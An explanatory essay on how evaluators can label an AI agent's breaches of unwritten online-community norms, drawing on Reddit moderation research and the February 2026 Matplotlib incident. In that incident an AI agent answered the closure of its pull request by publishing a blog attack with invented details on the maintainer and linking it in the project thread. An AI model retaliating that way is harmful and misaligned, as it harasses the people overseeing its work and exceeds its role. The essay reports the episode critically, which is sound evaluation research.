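# How to decide that an AI agent broke an unwritten norm of an online community

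## What is an unwritten norm, and what does it mean to say that an agent broke one?

An unwritten norm is an expectation about conduct that members of a community share and enforce but that no posted rule states. Online communities have many of them. Regulars on a beginners' forum, for example, may expect people to answer naive questions without mockery, and members of a trading group may expect a seller to honor a price once a buyer has accepted it. Newcomers mostly learn these norms by watching others or by being corrected when they break one.

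AI agents now take part in some of these communities. An agent here means an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment by itself. It can post, reply, trade or submit work without anyone approving each step. To measure how often agents misbehave among people, an evaluator has to count breaches, but an unwritten norm has no text to compare the act against. Posted rules may help a little. The evaluator can also use moderators' records, members' reactions, panels of human raters, and language models acting as judges, but all of these sources produce errors. Estimating how many errors they produce requires first defining what it means to say that an agent "broke a norm", because people can mean several different things by it.

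### The Matplotlib case

In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a plotting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers maintain the library on GitHub, a site for hosting code. Contributors propose changes there by opening a "pull request", which a maintainer either merges into the library or closes. Scott Shambaugh closed the agent's request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes the closure as routine, because after a surge of low-quality submissions from coding agents, the project had begun to require that any new code have a human behind it who could show that they understood it. The agent had also picked a task tagged "good first issue". Shambaugh explains in a follow-up post that he spent longer writing up the task than the fix would have taken, so that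 a beginner could learn from it.

The agent responded with a blog post entitled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post blamed the closure on prejudice and insecurity, and used Shambaugh's own past contributions to present him as a hypocrite. Shambaugh said some of the details were invented. The agent then linked to the post in the pull-request thread, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted at the time. A second post, *Two Hours of War*, appeared under the name of the agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun (2026). Its list of next steps included "Document future incidents to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent later apologized, but the attack stayed online.

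Most readers of this story will feel that the agent did something wrong, but it is harder to say which norm it broke and where to find that norm.

### Norms, rules and sanctions

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines norms as the rules of a group that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. Norms can influence behaviour without being codified, and social pressure and sanctions keep them in place. A sanction is any reaction that marks conduct as unacceptable, from a removal or ban to something as slight as a downvote, a rebuke or silence. A posted rule is a requirement that the community or platform has published. Posted rules and norms only partly overlap, since a community can post a rule that nobody takes seriously and can enforce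 expectations that nobody has posted.

The word "norm" also covers two things that an evaluator has to keep apart: descriptive norms, which concern what members actually do, and injunctive norms, which concern what they approve or disapprove of. Suppose that most first-time contributors to a software project never read its contribution guide, and that the maintainers resent this. An agent that skipped the guide would follow the descriptive norm but break the injunctive one, so the fact that a behavior is common is weak evidence that it is acceptable. Rarity is equally weak evidence of a breach. For example, hardly anyone publishes a blog post praising a maintainer who has just rejected their code, but nobody would object to such a post.

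The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has an account of social norms that joins the two and adds a condition. In her view, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* summarises it, norms are rules that people have a conditional preference to follow, and the conditions are expectations about other people. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others do and will do. Normative expectations are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. Put schematically, a rule R is a social norm for situations of type S in some group if enough members prefer to follow R in S, provided they believe

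- that enough of the others follow R in S, and
- that enough of the others think that one ought to follow R in S.

If these beliefs go, the preference to conform goes too.

The reason for the condition is that Bicchieri thinks social norms deal with what game theorists call mixed-motive games, in which everyone can gain from cooperation but each person is also tempted to do something else. Code review fits this fairly well. A contributor whose work is rejected might get somewhere by shaming the maintainer in public, but if every such contributor tried it, volunteers would stop reviewing and everybody would be worse off. A norm of taking rejection civilly turns the problem into one of coordination, where each person shows restraint because they expect others to do the same. Once they stop expecting it, they go back to pursuing their own interests.

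An unwritten norm consists of the beliefs and preferences of the community's members. An agent's act can go against what members expect of one another even if the agent has no beliefs or preferences of its own, so an evaluator doesn't need to decide whether it has any.

Second, much depends on how broadly we define the situation S. If S is "a maintainer has closed a contributor's pull request", Matplotlib's members had plenty of experience on which to base expectations. If S is "a maintainer has closed an AI agent's pull request", they had almost none. Shambaugh knew of no earlier incident like it, and he told the agent in the thread that people were still developing norms for how humans and agents deal with each other. Under the narrow definition, there may not yet have been a social norm to break. Shambaugh's reply supports the broad definition, since he held the agent to the standard that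 the project expects of all contributors. Whether members in general would also hold agents to that standard is an empirical question that one case cannot answer.

### What the agent broke

The episode contains at least three acts: submitting the code, publishing the attack, and linking to the attack in the project's thread.

Submitting the code went against a posted policy, although the policy may not have mentioned agents at the time. A copy of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* from before the incident requires people who use generative AI as an aid to fully understand their changes and be able to explain them, but doesn't mention bots or agents. By 23 February, when Golin (2026) proposed that another software project adopt the policy, it also strictly forbade posting AI-generated content through "automated tooling such as bots or agents". It is unclear whether Matplotlib added that sentence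 before or after the incident. Either way, Shambaugh already took the policy to require a human in the loop.

The posted text gave less support for reserving beginners' tasks for humans. The older guide's description of "good first issues" as particularly suited to new contributors did not mention AI. Shambaugh's closing comment relied instead on a discussion in the issue thread. At that time, a newcomer could have learned of this expectation only from that discussion or from the maintainers. Matplotlib has since made it a posted rule, warning in its current guide that it will close AI-generated pull requests on these issues.

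No contribution policy addressed what a contributor may write about a maintainer on a personal website. Matplotlib's Code of Conduct covers only community spaces and people who officially represent the community, and the agent's blog seems to fall outside both categories. The comment with the link did appear in a community space, and it broke a posted rule, because the older guide already banned posting language-model output as comments on GitHub. But that violation had little to do with why anybody was angry, since a polite thank-you from the agent would have broken the same rule.

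In the thread, Shambaugh cited the Code of Conduct and added that the response would be inappropriate in any context, whether or not there was a written policy. He wrote that the right first step would have been a comment asking for an explanation. That is about the closest thing in the episode to a statement of the unwritten norm, which is that a contributor who disagrees with a closure takes it up with the maintainers and does not attack the person who made it. Shambaugh also had the standing to enforce the norm, because Matplotlib's *Community management guide* makes every maintainer a moderator on GitHub, with authority to "clarify and enforce our standards of expected behavior" as a supplement to the Code of Conduct.

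Saying that an *agent* broke the norm is also a claim about authorship, for which the evidence is weaker. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously with an account that Shambaugh reproduces and nobody has verified. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents, and the operator switched it between models from several companies. The operator had told it to find bugs, open pull requests and blog often, and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and reported responding to the bad feedback only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six more days. A file defining its personality contained the lines "Don't stand down"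 and "Champion Free Speech", along with an instruction not to be an asshole.

Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. These are his own estimates, and he was the target of the attack. Part of his evidence is an activity log in which, he reports, the attack appeared eight hours into a continuous 59-hour stretch of work. An evaluator needs to distinguish these possibilities too, because a post written by a human would still be a breach, but it would be an error to count it against agents. The evaluator should therefore record whether the act broke a norm separately from who performed it. Blame is also a separate question, and Shambaugh's view was that responsibility for an agent's conduct rests with whoever deployed it.

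### Labels and targets

A label is the recorded verdict on one act: "breach", "no breach", "contested" or "unknown". An evaluation's ground truth is the set of labels it treats as correct, and a label's target is the exact fact it is meant to record. The question "Did the agent break the norm?" does not specify a target, because at least four different facts could make the answer yes. The table applies each of them to two of the agent's acts.

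| Target | Submitting the code | Publishing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators would remove it or ban its author | Yes. Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine | Yes, in the normal run of things. Shambaugh wrote that such attacks would ordinarily warrant an immediate ban |
| Most members disapprove of it | Unknown. The maintainers were still discussing their AI policy | Probably, but nobody polled the members |
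| Members expect other members to disapprove | Probably, given the posted policy | Probably, but nobody asked them |
| A sanction followed | Yes, the closure | A public rebuke did. An immediate ban did not |

The attack shows that the first and last of these can lead to different verdicts. Shambaugh said that a ban would be the normal response but held off to see how a first-of-its-kind situation would develop. On that day's evidence, an evaluator who counts only bans would have to record "no breach" for conduct that the moderator called wholly inappropriate, while one who counts rebukes would record "breach".

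Members of a community can also expect others to disapprove of something when most don't. Norms rest on self-fulfilling expectations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many persist although they are inefficient and "even widely unpopular". Suppose an agent posts a link to its operator's product on a forum with 100 regulars. Thirty-five regulars disapprove, but eighty wrongly believe that most of the others do, so they never post such links themselves. The moderators would leave the link up, and a few people downvote it. The label depends on which target is used. Majority disapproval and the moderators' view both give "no breach", while members' expectations of each other and the downvotes both give "breach".

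Of the four targets, expected disapproval is closest to a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, though it captures only the normative half of her condition. But someone who wants to know whether an agent will be banned should use the first target, and someone who cares about how many people it annoys should use the second. Evaluators should specify which target they mean, because raters asked only "did this break a norm?" will each choose their own, and some of their disagreement will then come from answering different questions.

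### How a label can be wrong

The agent defended its pull request by claiming that the code was good. That claim could be tested independently of anyone's opinion by running the code and timing it. The maintainers did look further into the speed-up, and decided that it was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having. There is no equivalent test for whether the attack broke a norm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* describes normativity as "socially constituted". For the norms of an online community, this means that without what its members do, approve of and expect, there would be nothing for a label to match.

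The attitudes are facts, however, and a label can be wrong about them. If a breach is defined as something most regular members would disapprove of, and only 35 in 100 would, then the label "breach" is false, however confident the person who gave it. Checking the label means measuring the same attitudes better, with more members or better-informed ones.

The Matplotlib case shows some of the ways an evaluation can go wrong. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog and had not read his account or the full thread. Most of these commenters were presumably not members of the project either. A panel of such readers might well find no breach, but its verdict would be little evidence of what Matplotlib's contributors expect of each other. Relying on press coverage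 instead of the thread was also risky, because the technology site Ars Technica ran a story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew it. An evaluator could also use the wrong version of the project's guide. The current guide bans AI-generated work for beginners' issues, so anyone who judged the February pull request by it would record a breach of a rule that the older guide did not contain.

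## How much can a community's posted rules tell an evaluator?

Labels are easiest to get from posted rules. An evaluator collects every posted rule that applies to a community, checks each of the agent's acts against them, and labels an act a breach if it violates one. This doesn't require access to moderators' logs or a panel of raters.

A language model can compare a comment with a community's posted rules. As a simple baseline in *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT the rules and a comment, and asked it to answer "unsafe" if the comment broke any rule and "safe" otherwise. In *The Gray Area* (2026), the models also received the community's name and description, and had to give the number of the broken rule whenever they chose removal. The number lets anyone look up the rule and dispute whether it was broken.

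Labels made this way depend heavily on what communities put in their rules. Much of the research on these rules is about Reddit, a discussion site made up of topic communities, called subreddits, that volunteers moderate.

### What communities write down

Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, examined 1,000 subreddits by hand. Only 523 had any rules, with an average of about seven each. They sorted these rules into 24 overlapping types, such as harassment, spam, spoilers and formatting. They then trained classifiers on this sample and ran them on 100,000 subreddits, of which 23,752 appeared to have rules. The larger sample extended further into barely active communities, which probably explains why a smaller share had rules.

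The data are from 2016 and 2017, so the proportions may well have changed. But a community without posted rules can still have norms. Seventy-five of the 1,000 subreddits seemed to be places where a few friends talked, and only 6% of those had posted rules, though friends expect things of one another without writing them down.

Whether a subreddit had rules depended mostly on how active it was, but the content of those rules seemed to depend more on its topic than on its size or age. For example, 56% of art subreddits had a rule about copyright, and every drug-related subreddit restricted advertising, although the topic groups were too small for firm conclusions. Only 3% of the rules appeared word for word in more than one subreddit, so an evaluator can't apply one general rulebook everywhere.

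A subreddit's own list of rules is also incomplete, because Reddit has a content policy for the whole site and its users have written 56 guidelines called "Reddiquette". Only 164 of the 100,000 subreddit descriptions mentioned the content policy or terms of service. An evaluator who collected only the subreddit's rules would miss the site-wide ban on misleading impersonation, which an agent posting under a real person's name would break.

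In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) studied how a community's rules relate to members' views of its governance. Those views improved immediately after moderators added a rule, but the effect diminished after six months. An evaluator who surveys members just after moderators add a new rule may therefore record a temporary improvement in those views.

*The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) covers Reddit's rules from 2011 to 2023 and shows how hard it is even to say what a rule is about. Three people sorted a sample of rules into 12 categories. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.654. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

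κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If all 12 categories were equally common, a kappa of 0.654 would mean that two coders agreed on about 68% of the rules. The best of three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the coders' majority verdict 67% of the time. Disagreement about a rule's category matters little for a plain "breach" or "no breach" label, since an act can break a rule whatever its category. It matters more to an evaluator who wants to report, for example, that an agent committed twice as many acts of harassment as of spam.

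### Which rules moderators cite

Rule texts alone don't show how anyone applies them. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, assembled cases in which a moderator had connected a particular comment to a particular rule. They built the dataset, NormVio, as follows:

1. They took the 100,000 subreddits with the most subscribers and collected each moderator's latest 500 comments.
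2. They kept the replies to removed comments in which the moderator cited a rule by number or repeated its exact text.
3. They recovered the removed comments, and the conversations leading up to them, from an archive of Reddit data. This produced about 20,000 threads. The archive lacked the removed comment in another 21,000 cases.
4. For comparison they added about 32,000 threads that moderators had left alone, matching each removal with up to two conversations of similar length under the same post.
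5. They trained classifiers on Fiesler and colleagues' hand-coded rules, used them to sort the cited rules into 21 types, and merged these into nine.

The mix of rules in these roughly 52,000 threads differs sharply from the mix of violations. Formatting accounted for 26% of the rules but only 7% of the violations, while general incivility accounted for 14% of the rules and 51% of the violations. Park and colleagues conclude that communities don't enforce most of their rules. That may be too strong, because NormVio doesn't record badly formatted comments that moderators removed without explanation.

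The second step matters more for unwritten norms because the researchers dropped any removed comment if the moderator's reply cited no rule (for example, "we don't do that here"). NormVio therefore contains no removals that moderators justified only by an unwritten norm. Some breaches of unwritten norms may even be among the comparison threads, which serve as examples of acceptable conduct. Park and colleagues acknowledge that those threads can include violations that moderators missed.

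The classifiers trained on NormVio are now mainly of historical interest. They used BERT, a small language model by today's standards, and the best reached an F1 score of 78.64 out of 100. F1 is high only when a classifier finds most violations and raises few false alarms. Later researchers used models that take the rules as input. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025), in *Asking For It*, trained models to pick the rule that best applies to a comment from a community's full set. *The Gray Area* prompted general-purpose models, including GPT-5 Mini, but newer models have since overtaken that generation too.

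In the 2021 results, Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, missed 42% of the violations, so an evaluator shouldn't use toxicity as a stand-in for norm-breaking. A classifier that saw only the comment found 39 of the 205 harassment violations in the test set, while one that also saw the subreddit's name found 144. The name seems to help partly because communities file the same conduct under different rules. For example, r/classicwow, a subreddit for a version of World of Warcraft, had no separate harassment rule, so moderators removed harassing comments under the civility rule.

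### Written rules and enforced norms

A community may write down an expectation, enforce it, do both, or do neither. The table compares the labels that rule matching produces with the labels an evaluator would want if the goal were to identify behavior that members expect other members to disapprove of.

| Expectation | Example | Rule matching | Expected disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written and enforced | Someone on r/classicwow calls another player a "stupid idiot", and a moderator removes the comment under "Be civil and respectful" | Breach | Breach |
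| Written but not enforced | An agent downvotes a post in a community with a "no downvoting" rule that members ignore | Breach | Probably no breach |
| Unwritten but enforced | The Matplotlib agent publishes an attack on the maintainer who closed its request, and he rebukes it | No breach | Probably breach |
| Unwritten and not enforced | A newcomer asks a question without searching old threads. Some regulars wish people would search first, but they answer without complaint | No breach | No breach |

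Sixty of the 523 subreddits with rules in Fiesler and colleagues' sample had a rule about voting. Such rules are hard to enforce because Reddit doesn't show moderators who cast a vote. An evaluator with access to an agent's activity log can see its votes, and could record hundreds of breaches that nobody in the community noticed or would have minded.

The Matplotlib row matters most to an evaluator of unwritten norms, because rule matching misses the acts that the evaluation is meant to count. Kim and colleagues note that subreddits often operate with implicit standards, so in their main method they try to extract those standards from past removals instead of from the rules.

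An absence of sanctions is evidence against a norm only if people have done the thing in question without being sanctioned. An expectation that nobody enforces is closer to a wish than to a norm, but a norm that nobody has broken yet has no history of enforcement either. Before February 2026, Matplotlib's maintainers had presumably never rebuked an agent for a personal attack, because no agent had made one.

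### Vague rules and missing rules

"Be civil" is a posted rule, but an evaluator can't apply it without knowing what the community counts as civil. A blunt correction might be normal among kernel programmers and rude in a support group. The rule's text is the same in both places, so the evaluator needs other evidence of what each community accepts. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* gives examples of rules that range from the specific "Do not post users' personal information" to the vague "don't be a dick".

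Moderators also often cite vague rules. In the NormVio dataset, 51% of violations fall in a category of rules like "Be civil". For these violations, the moderator cited a posted rule but had to rely on an unwritten sense of what it covers. If an evaluator gives such a rule to a model, the result depends on how the model interprets civility, which may differ from how the community does.

Posted rules also don't cover conduct that nobody foresaw. Matplotlib's rules, for example, seem not to have covered an attack published on an agent's own blog. Communities do add rules, as r/changemyview and Wikipedia have done for AI, but they tend to do so after someone has caused a problem, so there is usually no rule against something the first time an agent does it.

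A match between the agent's action and a specific rule that moderators enforce is good evidence of a breach. When no rule matches, the evaluator has only weak evidence either way and should record "unknown" until they have checked another source.

### The case for using rules anyway

Posted rules are a fairer basis for judging an agent because the agent, or the person who deployed it, could have read them before acting. One of Reddiquette's guidelines is to read a community's rules before submitting anything. It is harder to blame a newcomer for an expectation that only regulars know. Because posted rules are public, an operator who thinks a label is wrong can also cite them to dispute it.

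Posted rules are also fairly stable. They do change, and moderators enforce them inconsistently, as Samory and colleagues point out, but an evaluator can save a dated copy of a rule and apply the same words to every agent. To record a community's attitudes at a given time, the evaluator would have to run a survey.

Software can check compliance with some rules with almost no error. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a Reddit feature that checks a draft against rules that moderators have configured and blocks posting until the draft complies. One such rule requires a post to end with a question mark. An evaluator doesn't need a judge for rules like this, but does need to log the agent's attempts, because if the feature blocks five drafts and accepts the sixth, the public page will show only the sixth.

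### Displaying a rule changes behavior

Writing down a community's unwritten norms would make labeling easier for an evaluator, but it would also change the conduct under study. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms* (Matias, 2019) reports the best evidence of this, from a field experiment on r/science, a subreddit with about 13 million subscribers.

For 29 days in 2016, software displayed a message about the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reproduces the message, which included a warning that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and gave the number of moderators as 1,200. Matias explains in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* that the moderators adjusted the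 page so they couldn't see which discussions carried the message. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments from newcomers. A comment counted as following the rules if moderators didn't remove it.

Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of staying up. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average. Out of 100 newcomer comments without the message, moderators would remove about 48. With the message, there would be 170 comments, and moderators would remove about 67. The rate of breaches therefore fell while the number probably rose, a possibility that Matias raises. An evaluation of agents should report both figures, because the same community can look better or worse depending on which one is used.

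The experiment can't show whether individuals behaved better or whether different people chose to comment. The effect on participation may also vary. In an earlier analysis, Matias (2016) found that displaying rules cut newcomer comments by about 65% in question-and-answer sessions with scientists. But there were only 24 of these sessions, they displayed a different message, and he had not planned the comparison in advance.

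Other reminders have had less effect. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people messages on a simulated newsfeed, including some about social norms. None significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content. The r/science message may have worked better because it listed specific rules that real moderators enforced.

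People can also learn a community's norms without a message about them. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, studied political subreddits with distinctive levels of toxicity and found that newcomers had already adjusted to the local level by their first comment, compared with their behavior elsewhere. If an evaluator puts the rules in an agent's prompt, good conduct may show only that the agent follows instructions. To test whether it can pick up norms as newcomers do, the evaluator has to give it the community's past discussions and leave the rules out.

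## What do moderation records show, and what do they miss?

Moderators enforce unwritten norms as well as posted rules, and moderation records log what they and their automated tools removed, approved or punished. If an agent posted in a live community, the evaluator can check whether moderators removed the post. If it acted in a simulation, the evaluator can use past removals to estimate whether moderators would have removed the post. Both methods label a post by whether moderators would remove it, which may differ from whether members expect one another to disapprove of it.

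### From removed comments to a list of norms

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet’s Hidden Rules*, tried to infer Reddit's norms from its removals. They had no access to moderators' logs, so they reconstructed the removals from outside, between May 2016 and March 2017:

1. They saved comments from Reddit's public stream as people posted them.
2. After 24 hours they requested each comment again. If a moderator or a Reddit administrator had removed it, the word "removed" appeared in place of the text. If the author had taken it down, the word was "deleted".
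3. They looked up the original text of each removed comment in their saved copy. This produced about 4.6 million comments.
4. They discarded the warnings posted by AutoModerator, Reddit's configurable moderation bot. They also discarded more than a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove everything underneath a bad comment.
5. They dropped subreddits that were mostly not in English or had fewer than 5,000 removals. That left 2.8 million removals from 100 subreddits.

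These removals came with no stated reasons, so the researchers looked for patterns by training a separate text classifier for each subreddit, using its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million comments to predict, for example, whether the moderators of r/science would have removed a comment from r/nba. A clustering algorithm put subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions into six groups of 3 to 43 subreddits, and left four subreddits ungrouped.

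The researchers looked for norms at three levels. For macro norms, which hold across most of the site, they examined comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove. For meso norms, which a group of subreddits shares, they picked comments that classifiers inside the group would remove and most others would not. They did the same for micro norms, which belong to a single subreddit.

A topic model, which sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together, divided each set of comments into ten topics. Three people then read ten comments from each topic and described in a line or two the norm those comments seemed to break. They agreed on 68 of 100 topics and could not identify a norm in the other 32. The final list has 8 macro, 21 meso and 15 micro norms.

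| Level | Examples of breaches | Where moderators enforce the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Personal attacks, racist or homophobic slurs, pornographic links, criticism of moderators | Most of the 100 subreddits |
| Meso | A comment that only says thank you | A group that includes r/IAmA and r/explainlikeimfive, among others |
| Meso | Jokes and sarcasm | A group that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians |
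| Micro | Explanations based on high-school science | r/askscience |
| Micro | Guessing at other people's motives | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |

An outsider would have trouble guessing the norm against comments that only say thanks. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that these comments please the person thanked but are noise for everyone else following the discussion. An agent trained to be polite might break this norm many times a day, and a panel of raters who didn't know the community would probably see nothing wrong.

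Some of the norms match posted rules, such as r/askscience's rule against personal anecdotes. The researchers report that far more match no posted rule, but they give no percentage. For example, moderators of r/AskReddit removed comments that cited Wikipedia to support an argument, although no written rule prohibited this.

### How much weight the list can bear

The classifiers were not very accurate, with an average F1 score of 71.4% on test sets in which half the comments were removals. In a real community, removals are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 71 of every 100 removed comments and wrongly flags 29 of every 100 that stayed up, which would give roughly the reported score. If moderators remove 100 comments out of 10,000, the classifier will flag 71 of those and 2,871 that stayed up, so an evaluator could not use it alone to label an agent's posts.

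The study avoids the worst of this problem because moderators somewhere had removed every comment it examined, and because it relied on comments where many classifiers agreed. But agreement among the 96 classifiers is weaker evidence than agreement among 96 independent judges would be, because the classifiers were all trained on Reddit comments by the same method and can share the same mistakes.

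Some entries on the list, such as "talking about guns", "references to history" and "excessive hedging", don't look much like norms. The example of a comment that breaks a norm against disagreement opens with "i totally see where your coming from", and it is hard to believe that most members of 43 subreddits would disapprove of that. These entries may describe subjects and phrases that happened to be common among removed comments. The list is best treated as a set of hypotheses to check with a community's members. It is also old, since one of the eight macro norms concerns arguments about Donald Trump in 2016 and 2017.

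The removed comments are public. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) also labels over 40,000 of them with the macro norm they broke. For each macro norm, the researchers took the 5,000 or so comments that best fitted the corresponding topic in their topic model, without anyone reading them one by one. An evaluator who tests a model judge on these labels is therefore partly measuring how well the judge agrees with the topic model.

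In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim and colleagues mainly try to recover the criteria behind past removals, though their simple baseline used posted rules. They train an interpretable model on a community's moderation history and produce a table of words and phrases, each scored by how strongly it is associated with removal. Predictions from these tables come close to those of less transparent neural models. The tables also show that communities that appear to share a norm enforce it differently, for instance by tolerating different kinds of language.

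Such a table is easier to check than a classifier's guess, because a moderator can look at an entry and say whether it is right. But a word can score highly because a filter removes every comment that contains it, whether or not anyone objects to the word. Word scores also can't capture a norm that depends on context. "Have you read the manual?" may be helpful in one thread and a sneer in another.

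### Unwritten norms that are easy to state

Norms that moderators enforce but have not posted as rules might be hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test this. It covers decisions about texts in seven fields, from mathematics to humor, including removals from nine of the subreddits in the 2018 collection.

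For each kind of decision they compared two models. One saw only a text's scores on a set of criteria, some checked by a program and others by a language model that read a written description. The other was trained on the texts and the decisions directly, so it could also pick up patterns that no criterion described. The researchers measured both by AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen removed text above a randomly chosen kept one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable judgment that the criteria capture is

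articulated share = (AUC of the criteria model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit for short fiction, the criteria model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the share is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%. Across humor, creative writing and academic peer review, the criteria captured between 61% and 85%. Those figures also cover votes and prizes, so they are not estimates for moderation. They suggest that people can state much, but not all, of what makes such decisions predictable.

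Spangher and colleagues list the subreddit's rules among the information that moderators have when they decide. This need not conflict with the 2018 finding that most enforced norms match no rule, because people may be able to state a norm that the community hasn't posted. r/AskReddit had no rule against citing Wikipedia in an argument, yet the norm fits in one short sentence. The three people who coded the 2018 topics described 68 of them in a line or two each, even though they were mostly reading as outsiders.

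An evaluator can therefore study removals, write descriptions of many unwritten norms, and give them to raters or a model judge. When a norm can't be described well enough, examples may work instead. The 32 topics that nobody could describe might involve such norms, but they might also be classifier noise or comments that made sense only in their original conversation.

Comparisons between removed and kept texts are easy to get wrong. If the removed comments all date from 2016 and the kept ones from 2020, a model can tell them apart by the events people mention, and its high score will not be evidence about norms. Spangher and colleagues drew their kept texts evenly from the same eleven months as the removals and stripped moderators' notices from both sets. They also tested their checks by planting flaws, including a sample of jokes in which the date revealed the answer, and the checks detected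 them.

### Breaches that moderators leave up

A study of removals can't show how many breaches stayed up. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated this for 97 of the same 100 subreddits in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*. They counted any comment that broke one of the eight macro norms as a breach, after broadening the definitions of two norms.

Most comments break no macro norm, so reading a purely random sample would have wasted most of the readers' time. Park and his coauthors instead trained a classifier for each subreddit and flagged any comment that at least 80 of the 97 would remove. Crowd workers who had passed a training test then read samples of the flagged comments, with three workers to a comment. About one flagged comment in five turned out to be a breach. The first author read a sample of unflagged comments and found that about 1%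 were breaches. The overall rate combines the two:

P(breach) = P(flagged) × P(breach | flagged) + P(not flagged) × P(breach | not flagged)

In r/videos, for example, the classifiers flagged about 25% of comments. That gives 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01, or just under 6%. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times on resampled data to see how much the result varied.

| | May 2016 to March 2017 | December 2020 |
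|---|---|---|
| Share of comments left up that broke a macro norm | 6.25% | 4.28% |
| 95% confidence interval | 5.36% to 7.13% | 2.50% to 6.26% |
| Share of all such breaches that moderators removed | 4.86% | 10.54% |

Moderators therefore removed about one breach in twenty in the first period and one in ten in the second. Because that share changed, trends in removals are misleading. For every 10,000 comments left up, the figures imply that removed breaches rose from about 32 to 50 while total breaches fell from about 657 to 478, so anyone who counted only removals would have concluded that behavior was getting worse.

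Moderators also missed some kinds of breach much more often than others. In the first period they removed 35% of pornographic links but only about 4% of misogynistic or vulgar slurs. At those rates, an agent that posted slurs would have far fewer removals on record than one that posted the same number of pornographic links. The links may be easier to catch because a filter can recognize the address.

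Most removals probably weren't for breaking macro norms. Park and colleagues estimate that over 16 million breaches of these norms stayed up in the first period. If moderators removed 4.86% of all breaches, they removed roughly 0.8 million, less than a third of the 2.8 million removals in the collection. The rest were presumably for breaking local norms or posted rules, or were mistakes. An evaluator interested in a community's own unwritten norms would find most of the evidence among these remaining removals.

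It is unclear whether moderators missed all these breaches or tolerated many of them. The crowd workers judged each comment by general definitions, without seeing the conversation around it. A political subreddit might accept an inflammatory remark that the workers counted as a breach. If the communities accepted half of the apparent breaches left up, the removal rates would rise to about 9% and 19%, and moderators would still have left most breaches up. When the researchers excluded political and sexual subreddits, breaches still made up 5.26% of the comments left up in the first period.

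The count is also too low because it leaves out every breach of a local norm and every comment that is offensive only in context. Nobody has a comparable estimate for norms like the one against comments that only say thanks.

### Why a perfect labeler would score badly

Evaluators often test a new labeling method by comparing its labels with moderators' decisions. Breaches that moderators missed can make the results nearly meaningless. Suppose 500 of a community's 10,000 comments are breaches, and moderators remove 50 of them, along with 20 other comments by mistake.

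| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| No breach | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

A perfect labeler flags exactly the 500 breaches. If removals are the reference, its precision, the share of flagged comments that moderators removed, is 50/500, or 10%. Its recall, the share of removed comments that it flagged, is 50/70, or 71%. Nine in ten of the comments it flags therefore count as false alarms, although they are all breaches that the moderators left up.

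A labeler that copied the moderators would score 100% on both measures while finding only a tenth of the breaches. Overall agreement is an even worse guide, because a labeler that never flags anything agrees with the moderators on 99.3% of comments, while the perfect labeler agrees on 95.3%.

Balanced test sets hide the problem. If the evaluator takes all 70 removed comments and a random 70 of those left up, only about three of the second group will be breaches. The perfect labeler now flags 50 removed comments and the three that were left up, for a precision of 94%, although neither the labeler nor the moderators have changed. High scores on balanced sets, like those in the 2018 study, are therefore not evidence that the underlying record is complete.

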